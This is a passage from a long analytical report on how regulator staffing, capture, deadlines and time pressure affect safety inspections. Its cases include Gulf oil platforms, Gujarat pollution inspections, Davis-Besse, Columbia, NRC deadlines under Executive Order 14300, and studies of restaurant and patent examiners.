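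This is the best evidence that losing inspectors can itself cause harm, because the rules and penalties for federally chartered thrifts were the same in every district. A mine or an oil platform may respond less strongly to losing inspectors, because thrifts had unusual reasons and opportunities to take risks. Deposit insurance let the owners of a weak thrift keep the profits from risky investments while the insurance fund took most of the losses, and Congress had just allowed thrifts to make new kinds of loans that few of their managers understood. The loss of supervisors was also nearly total. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, examined a smaller difference in supervision. It found that the largest banks in a region receive more attention from supervisors than similar banks that rank lower, and that their loans are less risky even though they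 grow no more slowly.

### Extra inspectors on windy days

Muehlenbachs and colleagues found that weather over the Gulf of Mexico makes the number of inspectors sent to a platform vary almost at random. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and their office draws up the day's list before it knows where flying will be safe. If strong winds close only part of the district, the inspectors who were going there join colleagues on other flights. Some platforms therefore get an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

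The researchers studied 2,008 annual inspections from the Lake Jackson office between October 2003 and September 2010. The office covered such a large area that the weather often differed across it. They used the differences in wind speed between five buoys at 8 a.m. to predict how many inspectors would go on each visit, then compared sanctions on days with larger and smaller predicted teams.

An additional inspector led to more, and more severe, sanctions. The agency scores a warning as one point, an order to shut down a piece of equipment as two, and an order to shut down the whole platform as four. An extra inspector added more points than an average inspection produced in total. The agency could therefore have imposed heavier sanctions with the same staff by making fewer visits with larger teams, although the platforms it skipped would have gone uninspected.

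It is less clear whether the platforms became safer. Incidents fell substantially in the six and twelve months after a visit by a larger team, but the fall was not statistically significant. Only about 8% of inspections were followed by an incident within a year, so even a sample of 2,008 may be too small to confirm a fairly large effect. The sanctions may also have been too weak to change what operators did.

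### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of more inspections directly, working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, puts the sample at 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for some of these plants, which the researchers chose at random.

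According to the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues, these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet their compliance improved only slightly.

The main reason seems to be that the regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. It also reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. Random inspections were less likely to reach such plants. Duflo and colleagues calculated that, as a result, an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant only about half as much as a normal one. They then fitted a model of how plants and the regulator behave to the experiment. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three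 times as much as the same number of random ones.

The penalty for a moderately dirty plant in Gujarat was close to zero, and doubling the chance of such a small penalty changes very little. The American lotteries, by contrast, drew from industries or workplaces that the agencies had already identified as dangerous. An employer also has its own reason to fix a hazard that an inspector points out, because it pays for many of its injuries through insurance and lost work, whereas a factory that pollutes a river mostly harms other people.

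### Capture, penalties, skill and information

Regulatory capture is the most common rival explanation for what went wrong at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the offshore regulator that approved the Macondo well. According to this theory, a company has far more reason than the public to try to influence the regulator, because one strict decision can cost the company millions of dollars but benefits each member of the public very little. The company can offer gifts or jobs, supply most of the technical knowledge, or be friendly. If capture is the real problem, additional inspectors will be as lenient as the existing ones.

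At a July 2010 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2011), the chairman, Edolphus Towns, summarised two reports by the Interior Department's inspector general. The first, from 2008, is weak evidence about inspections because it concerned an MMS programme that collected royalties as oil instead of cash and did not inspect rigs. It found a "culture of ethical failure" in which senior employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex and abused drugs with their staff. The 2010 report is more relevant because it found that inspectors had improperly accepted gifts, and that at least one employee had inspected a company's operations while negotiating a job with it.

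Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, put more of the blame on the agency's leaders under several administrations. Years earlier, the committee had found that MMS staff who were supposed to check contracts had initialled them without reading them. Issa also told the hearing that the last MMS inspection of the Deepwater Horizon before the disaster required two inspectors, so that each could question the other's judgement, and that MMS sent a father and his son.

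Brian (2010), who headed the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, described less scandalous forms of capture. The last director of MMS under President George W. Bush became president of an offshore industry association 14 months after he left, and his predecessor at the association had also run MMS. She reported that, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, an inspector found a production facility still operating days after he had ordered it to stop. He asked to issue a second order, but his supervisor overruled him. She said inspectors were more likely to get into trouble for issuing a citation than for not issuing one.

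None of this shows how many faults went unrecorded. The research on Gulf inspection teams provides slightly more systematic evidence. In an earlier version of their paper, Muehlenbachs and colleagues found that inspectors who were more familiar with an operator imposed less severe sanctions. This is consistent with capture, although an inspector who knows a company well may also have good reason to trust it with a warning. The effect of larger teams is similarly ambiguous, because two inspectors can examine more equipment than one but are also harder to talk out of a citation. Platform staff reportedly used remarks such as "there goes my bonus" to try to dissuade inspectors from issuing citations.

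Capture and understaffing can also reinforce each other, since a regulator that lacks its own experts depends on the industry's. Brian complained that MMS deferred to companies, had too few inspectors and offered them low starting pay.

Another argument is that the shortage is itself a form of capture. An industry that cannot win over the inspectors can persuade politicians to fund too few of them or to limit what they may do. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in an earlier version of their paper, describe how the thrift industry's trade association won such limits. It blamed many failures in the Great Depression on examiners with too much discretion, and its lobbying led to the separation of examiners from supervisors. Examiners could not judge what a thrift's loans were worth or ask for corrections, so when the supervisors left Little Rock in 1983, most of the authority to act on a bad loan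 went with them.

Still, a regulator can end up short of staff or money without anyone in the industry wanting it. The thrifts' supervisors left because of an office move, and the federal staff cuts that made them harder to replace were part of the Reagan administration's general effort to shrink government. Budget decisions can also be inconsistent. In February 2010, MMS asked for money to hire six more inspectors. That same month, according to Representative John Mica, a Republican critic, the Obama administration proposed cutting $2 million from the agency's environmental reviews. In March, the administration announced plans to open more offshore areas to drilling.

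Companies often want a regulator to have enough staff to approve permits quickly. If an industry were deliberately keeping its regulator short of money, we would expect funding for inspections to shrink while funding for approvals stayed steady, and lobbying records should show companies asking for that.

People who blame weak penalties can point to Gujarat, where extra visits without serious consequences achieved little. Michael Bromwich, who took over the offshore agency after the spill, thought its sanctions were too weak. He was right about the fines, but the limits of the law were only part of the problem. Inspectors used their strongest sanction, an order to shut down a whole platform, in only about 2.4% of production inspections. The thrift study also suggests that weak penalties are not the whole explanation, because risk-taking rose in the Dallas district while the legal powers over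 thrifts stayed the same.

The role of skill is harder to judge because none of the four studies isolates it. The Dallas district lost people and experience at the same time. The outsiders who arrived in 1986 knew nothing about the individual thrifts but still ended the additional risk-taking, so local knowledge may matter less than general competence, or than simply having an inspector there. In the highway bridge study, inspectors missed loose nuts in about three out of four checks even when they had more than enough time. More inspectors of the same standard would also have missed many of them.

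Operators also control much of the information that inspectors use. Thrifts in the Dallas district reported rising capital while their real capital fell. PG&E's records described a type of pipe that no manufacturer made, and Massey kept hazards out of its official books. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. When records are wrong, spending more hours reading them helps only if inspectors know enough to doubt them or can take their own measurements.

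More than one of these explanations can be right. An operator corrects a fault because of an inspection only if an inspector comes, recognises the fault, is willing to record it and has the power to make the operator act. If each of these has a 50% chance, inspections lead to the correction of one fault in 16. Making sure that an inspector always comes would double that to one in eight, and so would perfect skill or perfect independence. But more visits will achieve very little if the operator has almost no reason to act on the findings, as with moderately dirty plants in Gujarat.

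### Fewer inspections and safer workplaces

Some industries have become safer while inspections declined. Recorded injury rates in American workplaces have fallen by more than half since the early 1990s, while over roughly the same period the average interval between federal OSHA visits more than doubled, by the AFL-CIO's estimate. Deaths in coal mines also fell steeply between 1982 and 2005, while the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) lost more than half its coal enforcement staff. One interpretation is that better machines, insurance costs and companies' own safety programmes prevent most injuries, and that inspectors matter little.

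Other factors probably explain the fall in the national injury rate, but that trend is almost no evidence about whether fewer inspections cause more injuries. Federal and state inspectors together visit about 1% of worksites a year. If the effect of a visit lasts five years, about 5% of worksites benefit at any time. Levine estimates that the high-hazard employers in the California study were about three times as risky as an average firm. If that holds for all inspected worksites, they would account for about 15% of injuries. Reducing those injuries by 9% would lower the national total by about 1.4%, and halving the number of inspections would raise it by about 0.7%. A change that small would not be visible in a national rate that was falling by more than half for other reasons.

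This calculation leaves out deterrence at workplaces that inspectors never visit, which could make the true effect larger. It also assumes that every inspection works as well as the ones in the lotteries, which probably overstates the effect. Either way, inspections can be well worth their cost and still have no visible effect on the trend.

The trends are uncertain because they depend on employers' own records, which are often incomplete. Jobs have also moved from factories to offices. A fall in ordinary injuries is also poor evidence about the risk of a disaster. MMS, for example, had given a safety award to Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon.

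It is hard to tell whether companies' own safety programmes reduce injuries, for similar reasons. OSHA runs a voluntary scheme for employers with good safety systems, and its members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. But Levine points out that employers need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. If 100 companies adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those companies could become members, so the scheme would look successful.

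### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

OSHA's recent staff losses offer a chance to test the effect of inspector numbers separately from other factors. If some offices lost many inspectors because they happened to reach retirement age at once, researchers could compare workplaces in those areas with workplaces elsewhere, as Kandrac and Schlusche did with thrifts. Researchers should measure injuries using compensation claims, because OSHA's own injury data may become less reliable as inspections decline.

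When banks alternate between supervisors, researchers can study the effect of strictness separately from the number of examiners. Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues of American banks that alternated between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. The banks took corrective action when the stricter supervisor arrived, and the researchers found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency. If that is right, hiring more examiners does not by itself make a lenient agency strict. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) uses the abolition of the federal thrift supervisor to study how strict supervision affects lending. The offshore reorganisation of 2010 would be a poor test because the government changed the agency's structure, rules and budget at about the same time.

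An agency could test for capture by moving inspectors between operators on a random schedule. If familiarity causes leniency, sanctions for the same kind of fault should become heavier when an equally experienced inspector who is new to the operator takes over. Randomly assigning experienced and novice inspectors would similarly measure the effect of skill. To test the effect of penalties, a regulator could repeat the Gujarat experiment in reverse, keeping the number of visits constant and raising the penalty for violations at a random half of the plants. It could also install monitors at some sites that report directly to its own staff, and compare these with sites where inspectors still rely on the operator's figures.

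Even accident investigators could help by examining a few similar sites where no accident happened. MSHA's reviewers did a little of this after Upper Big Branch, when they compared how often inspectors in District 4 and other districts had recorded sampling points as too wet to sample. If they had also reviewed several mines that did not explode and found the same incomplete inspections and overlooked trends in dust samples, we would have less reason to think that those failures explain the explosion at Upper Big Branch.

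## How do deadlines and costs reach the regulator's decisions?

A regulator with enough inspectors can still settle for a weaker check if someone is waiting for the result. Companies usually ask for a date that suits them rather than asking the regulator to ignore a fault. The date may be the next planned shutdown or, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, the delivery of a new aircraft, and the company can usually say what each week of delay will cost. Governments can also write their own timetables into law or cut the budget of an agency they consider slow.

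### Cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio, which FirstEnergy owned and ran in 2001. Inside its steel reactor vessel, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The vessel's lid, called the head, was about six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it to hold the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks out and stays wet.

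In spring 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found large cracks around several of its nozzles. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water leak, but a crack around it can make the nozzle snap off, and the reactor then loses cooling water through the hole. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all the owners of "highly susceptible" reactors planned to meet the deadline, except those of Davis-Besse and one other.

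The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown, already planned for 31 March 2002. At an assumed wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour, an 882-megawatt reactor produces about $635,000 worth of electricity a day, so an extra three-week shutdown would have cost about $13 million in lost sales.

NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by the end of the year and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the director of reactor regulation accepted a shutdown date of 16 February instead, with some extra precautions. FirstEnergy had asked for 90 days beyond the original date and got 47. The NRC did calculate the risk, but an extension of about half the request looks more like the result of bargaining than of that calculation.

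The inspection found cracks of about the size and number that NRC staff had predicted. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) recounts that on 6 March a machine repairing one nozzle moved unexpectedly. When workers removed the machine, the nozzle tipped over, which it could not have done in sound steel. They cleared away the boric acid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the head, and only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, kept the water in. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the Energy Department, attributes the discovery to chance.

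If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the backup systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another two to 13 months after 16 February, long enough to reach FirstEnergy's preferred date. The extra weeks of operation probably added less danger than the NRC's failure to notice the corrosion during the previous four years or more.

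### Did the owner's costs decide the date?

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. He noted that the decision fit one of the agency's performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, but was contrary to the purpose of the request for inspections. He also thought staff had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was whether they still had reasonable assurance that it was safe.

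The commissioners replied within ten days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, Meserve (2003), the chairman, wrote that they unanimously considered four of the five findings unjustified, unfair and misleading. He argued that the NRC considered a company's costs only once it was satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the reactor could run until 16 February. He said the original request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not. He called criticism of the staff's decision "Monday-morning quarterbacking" because they had predicted the cracks correctly and knew nothing about the hole. The commissioners accepted that staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they understood the extra precautions.

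Meserve was right that a bad discovery doesn't prove the earlier decision was wrong. But his claim that safety came first depends on the risk estimate, and GAO's consultants found serious problems with that estimate. The NRC had not analysed its uncertainty, which the consultants believed was large enough to make the estimate's usefulness questionable. GAO concluded that the estimate was too low but still exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for shutdown decisions, so staff used the guidance for licence changes. They took more than a year to give a rationale, and GAO could not tell from the records whether the decision had been reasonable.

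In its reply, the Commission also relied on FirstEnergy's justification. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about whether the reactor was safe to run beyond 31 December. The NRC had therefore been weighing a cost, which the company knew well, against the company's misleading account of the risk.

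All of this could have happened without anyone at the NRC putting money before safety. When a risk is very uncertain, staff have no obvious point at which safety is settled and they may start to consider costs. Instead, the expense of a shutdown can influence how much evidence they want before they insist on it. GAO noted that the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

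The deadline was also hard to defend. The staff had chosen 31 December because it gave owners five months to prepare, and Bell found that the staff were then asked why it was any safer than 1 January. That question has no answer, because one more day adds almost no risk. Even 47 days adds only about an eighth of a year's risk. But the same argument works against any date, including the new one when it arrives. The better question was whether FirstEnergy had shown that its reactor was different from those whose owners had agreed to inspect on time.

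### Vacancies and a rushed cleaning

The NRC inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse knew about several signs of a leak. After a repair in 1999, unexplained water loss was still between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with a historical low of about 0.06. FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, some of them with rust. But the water loss stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and the inspectors thought the company understood the problem and would fix it.

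The NRC set up a task force to find out what it had missed. The task force's working minutes, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), list facts that members had not yet fully verified. According to these notes, the plant had only one resident inspector for a year in 1999, the agency was slow to fill the senior resident's post, and the plant received few inspection hours compared with other plants in the region. The post of project engineer, who supports the residents from the regional office, was vacant for two eight-month periods. GAO dates the second vacancy from September 1999 to May 2000, a period that included the April 2000 refuelling shutdown, when plant staff photographed rust-coloured acid on the reactor head.

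A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. Neither resident had been trained on boric acid, according to the task force's notes, so a better-staffed office might have missed the problem too. GAO was also unsure that filling the vacancies would have been enough, because nuclear plants are so large and their owners write so many problem reports that inspectors with limited time can overlook something important. The region was sending its staff to plants with worse records, and the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, partly because NRC inspections had found so little wrong there.

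The NRC had also lost people who might have recognised the pattern from elsewhere. According to the notes, an office for studying operating experience once had more than 80 staff, but by 2002 the equivalent of two and a half people did that work. French operators had been replacing reactor heads because of cracked nozzles, and NRC staff had considered this an overreaction.

Cost and schedule pressure at FirstEnergy had weakened the evidence available to the NRC long before anyone discussed a shutdown date. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, the company postponed a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect. In the 2000 shutdown, workers could not remove all the acid because the restart schedule limited how long they had. The work records still described the head as clean, and many of the plant's own staff believed it was. When the NRC considered the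 delay in 2001, 19 months after the cleaning, it relied largely on the belief that the plant had carried out a strong visual inspection, according to the task force's notes.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. One of the 51 was to set minimum staffing levels for resident inspectors. Boger (2004), in *Closeout of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendation 3.3.5(3)*, reported a new standard under which permanent residents should fill their posts at least 90% of the time and any site that falls below this level gets a specific evaluation. For a site with two residents, 90% allows about ten weeks a year with one post empty. The measure would have exposed the staffing gap in 1999, but it doesn't assess whether inspectors know that boric acid corrodes steel.

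The repairs and the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, roughly 50 times the illustrative cost of an extra three-week outage. A company that had known about the hole would have gained by shutting down early. But managers who thought the risk was small compared it with a certain loss in December.

### A launch date at NASA

At Davis-Besse, the pressure came from a company the NRC regulated. NASA, by contrast, had no outside safety regulator for the space shuttle. It owned the shuttles, hired contractors to prepare them and employed the government inspectors who checked the contractors' work, so the same managers were responsible for the budget, the launch date and the inspections.

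The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam as a cause of the accident. NASA's budget had lost about 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. Over the same period, the shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000 to 17,500. The number of government employees in that workforce, who oversaw the contractors, fell from about 3,800 to 1,700, a larger proportional drop than among the contractors.

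From 1996 a single contractor, United Space Alliance, took over most of the work of preparing shuttles for flight. A 1995 review had described the shuttle as a mature system and recommended less duplication in safety checks. NASA cut the number of steps at which a government inspector had to check the work before it could continue, from more than 40,000 to about 8,500. The board found the remaining programme of mandatory government inspections at Kennedy Space Center inadequate and difficult to expand.

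The International Space Station was badly over budget. To show the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise, NASA committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module for the station, on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date would have taken ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the launch date.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. Managers asked for an explanation but let the due date slip until after Columbia's launch. Columbia's flight was a science mission that did not visit the station, but when engineers noticed the foam strike, much of the managers' concern was about whether it would delay later flights. While the crew was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite or telescope pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

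The board listed resource constraints and schedule pressure among the organisational causes. But shuttles had been losing foam since the first flight in 1981, and managers had learned to accept it long before anyone set a date for Node 2. The cuts in inspection points are an even weaker explanation for this accident, because NASA had no reliable way to find hidden flaws in applied foam. The launch date mattered more in the decisions after the October foam strike, when the schedule had no slack for a delay to investigate.

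### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions. It allowed no more than 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor, and no more than a year for an application to keep an existing one running. The order also required the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months.

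The deadlines also affect the agency's income. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for reviews, and fees covered 87% of its budget in fiscal year 2004. The White House complained that this arrangement rewarded slow reviews. The order enforces each deadline by capping the hourly fees, so the NRC cannot recover the full cost of a review that runs too long. The cap removes a reason to prolong reviews, but it also means that raising an awkward question late in a review costs the agency money.

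Several reviews have since finished early. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works heard in its *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the NRC had extended the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest renewal. The committee's Republican chair, Shelley Moore Capito, said this was nearly half the normal time and cost of two years earlier. The NRC had also issued a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor months ahead of schedule. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argued that investors will put their money elsewhere if the risk from regulatory uncertainty is too high, and that safety and timely decisions go together.

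The order deserves only part of the credit. The NRC was already reviewing TerraPower's application in 2024, and that July Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the agency to become more efficient. Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, also credited well-prepared applicants and the NRC's experienced staff. He quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" but was no longer the main one.

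Reviewers may have finished early because they stopped doing work that contributed nothing to safety, as Nieh said, or because they examined the same questions less closely. To find out which, the NRC could give a second team a sample of applications it has already reviewed, with no deadline, and count the significant problems that the first team missed.

Matthew Marzano, a commissioner who used to operate reactors, warned the senators that the NRC might be allowing "schedule pressure to drive outcomes". He argued that people make more errors when they have to move faster through complicated, connected tasks. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, was more worried about staff. The NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the proposed budget would remove another 196 full-time posts, or 7%,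 which implies a workforce of about 2,800. The net loss of 451 people equals about a sixth of that workforce. Commissioner Douglas Weaver told the committee that the NRC was looking to hire about 80 people, which would replace less than a fifth of that loss.

Crowell said the shortage had not yet slowed the agency down because it was handling applications for new reactors almost one at a time. He expected trouble when several arrived together for different technologies. This fits the simple queueing model, in which waiting times rise sharply only as an office nears full capacity. With fixed deadlines, reviewers cannot let the queue grow, so they would have to spend less time on each application. Weaver answered that the NRC was changing how it worked by concentrating on what mattered most to safety, not simply asking fewer people to do the same work faster.

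The NRC also plans to reuse test data from the Energy Department, which has its own programme to get new reactors running quickly. Nieh promised no "rubber-stamping", but according to FedScoop he did not directly answer questions about how the NRC would check that the data were valid. Those questions matter because, in the Davis-Besse case, the NRC's reviewers relied on an inspection they had not seen.

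Other critics worry less about the NRC's speed than about who sets it. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before they take effect, and the commissioners no longer publish their votes on them. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that the president's orders "have essentially broken the independence of the NRC". She also reports a proposal, since adopted in revised form, to cut reactor inspection hours. Nieh told the senators that the commissioners make their own decisions, but outsiders will find that harder to check without the published votes. The budget proposal would also cut funding by 24% for the NRC's inspector general, whose office challenged the Davis-Besse decision.

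### The queue at the Building Safety Regulator

In Britain, the political pressure came after the shortage. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator within the Health and Safety Executive. Since October 2023, developers in England have needed its approval before they start building a residential block at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator was supposed to decide within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many applicants were waiting more than six months.

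Each application needed a team that could include a fire engineer, a structural engineer and a registered building inspector, and there were too few of these specialists. Many applications were also incomplete or did not show how the building would meet the rules. Reviewers spend time on an inadequate application when they reject it and again when it comes back, so poor applications lengthened the queue for everyone.

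Developers complained that the delays were stopping them from building, and the government had promised 1.5 million new homes. In June 2025 ministers announced new leaders for the regulator, more than 100 extra staff and a faster process for some applications. They also decided to move it from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate body under the housing ministry, and that body took over in January 2026. The pressure over the backlog therefore led to more capacity, whereas the NRC was given its deadlines while it was losing staff. The move is also risky because the ministry that sponsors the regulator is responsible for the housing target. Lord Cullen objected to a similar combination of responsibilities at the Department of Energy after Piper Alpha.

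### When a deadline makes people safer

The queue in England also delayed safety work. Owners who wanted to remove dangerous cladding from tall buildings needed the same regulator's approval, and residents had to live with the cladding in the meantime. At the Minerals Management Service, the backlog in New Orleans included companies' requests to plug old wells before the next hurricane. A slow reviewer who prevents one bad project may also leave people exposed to a hazard that another project would remove.

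When a review has no deadline, nobody has to say which questions remain or who should answer them, so it can also go unnoticed that no one is doing the work. The Davis-Besse task force found no evidence that the NRC had carried out a 1991 action plan. The task force's notes describe the agency's programme for resolving safety questions common to many reactors as so slow and difficult that staff used bulletins instead. At the plant itself, a 1996 report about boric acid stayed open for about two years.

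The NRC's December deadline did some good even though the agency relaxed it. Without it, FirstEnergy would have kept the reactor running until the end of March, and other owners might have waited for their own refuelling shutdowns. That deadline required the operator to produce evidence, whereas Executive Order 14300 sets deadlines for the regulator to finish examining evidence, which gives an applicant less reason to answer a difficult question quickly.

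The effect of a deadline depends largely on what happens when it is missed. If the plant must close or the application fails, the operator has a reason to supply good evidence early. If the application is approved automatically or the regulator loses income, the pressure falls on the reviewers. Studies of drug approvals suggest that reviewers may then hurry their last decisions before the deadline. A regulator can reduce this risk by stopping the clock while it waits for missing information, and by requiring reviewers to list any check they did not complete, which at Davis-Besse would have included the check of the top of the reactor head.

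## How does time pressure change what an inspector reports?

Deadlines and budget cuts affect findings by changing what inspectors do, such as how long they look or how much they write down. This is hard to study at reactors, where there are few inspectors and nobody knows how many faults they missed. Most of the evidence comes from studies of checks on restaurants, patents, new drugs and company accounts, where researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of similar decisions.

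### Restaurant inspections near the end of a shift

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska and two counties in New Jersey and Illinois. Inspectors spent about an hour on the average visit and reported 2.4 violations. The study compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so the results can't simply reflect some inspectors being more lenient or some kitchens being dirtier.

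Inspectors cited 3.7% fewer violations at a visit for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They cited another 5% fewer if the visit was likely to run past the time they usually finished work. Together, these estimates imply that an inspector who starts such a visit after three hours of inspections cites about 15% fewer violations than she would first thing in the morning.

When a visit was likely to run late, inspectors made it 4.3% shorter but cited violations at about the same rate per hour, so they seem to have cited fewer violations because they stopped looking sooner. On the search curve, an inspector who normally finds half the faults would lose about 3% of her findings by stopping that much earlier, which is within the margin of error of the estimated 5% drop. On long days, inspectors also shortened their visits, but they cited fewer violations per hour too, as we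 would expect if they were tired.

At the end of a shift, inspectors cited 6.3% fewer non-critical violations, but there was no detectable change in citations for critical ones, which concern practices that lead more directly to illness. Inspectors also seem to have cited fewer violations of both kinds the more hours they had already worked, although the evidence is weaker for critical violations.

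In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel found that kitchens inspected at the end of a shift had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. This answers the possible objection that inspectors save the cleanest kitchens for last. A more serious weakness is that the end-of-shift effect is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for each hour of the day. They also assume that inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there, so a fresh inspector's excessive strictness would count as better detection.

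The total effect is modest. Estimates in the 2017 version imply that removing both the long-day and end-of-shift effects would increase citations by about 4.5%. The published abstract gives 11%, but that figure also assumes that each inspection's influence on the next doubles. The researchers calculate that 11% more citations could reduce hospital admissions for food poisoning by 44%. That is hard to believe, because they took the conversion rate from a study of Los Angeles restaurants that had to start displaying their hygiene grades, which gave the restaurants a strong reason to clean up regardless of what the inspectors wrote.

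### Patent examiners with half the time

Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications to check that an invention is new and not obvious. The US Patent Office gives them a set time for each application, and each promotion reduces that time by about 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within each technical group, so a promoted examiner has less time for similar work.

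Patent examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this to study the effect of review time. According to their 2014 working paper, which covers 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners, an examiner's grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points between grade 7 and grade 14. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

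The main difficulty in attributing the rise in grants to shorter review time is that the last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their work without a colleague's review. This independence may explain some of the rise, since about 81% of the cut in review hours for artificial intelligence applications comes before those promotions but only 46% to 72% of the rise in grants does, depending on what the researchers control for. It can't easily explain all of the rise, because the grant rate had already gone up by 5 to 13.5 percentage points before those promotions. Frakes and Wasserman had no direct measure of whether the additional patents were invalid, although their owners were less likely to renew them and later patents cited them less.

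Examiners have to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it. Obviousness takes the most work to show, because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why doing so would have been obvious. Examiners rejected applications on this ground less often when they had less time. Safety inspectors face a similar choice, since documenting a violation takes far more work than filing a clean report. A hurried inspector may settle for a lesser charge, or mention a fault to the manager informally instead of reporting it.

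Time pressure can also make people less lenient. Patent examiners have a quota to meet every two weeks, and before 2011 they completed a disproportionate share of their first reviews on the last day. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that examiners were far less likely to approve an application reviewed on that day. They often issued a poorly reasoned rejection, which counted towards the quota and gave them time to examine the application properly in the next round, whereas an approval would have been final.

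In 2011 the Patent Office added bonuses based on the average number of days examiners took. The share of first reviews completed on the last day fell by about half, and decisions no longer depended on the day the review was completed. Frakes and Wasserman compared the decisions with those of the European Patent Office on the same inventions and found no loss of accuracy. Spreading the pressure evenly over the two weeks seems to have reduced the last-day rush without making the reviews worse.

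### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund reviews of their applications, and in return the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has promised decisions by certain dates. In 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

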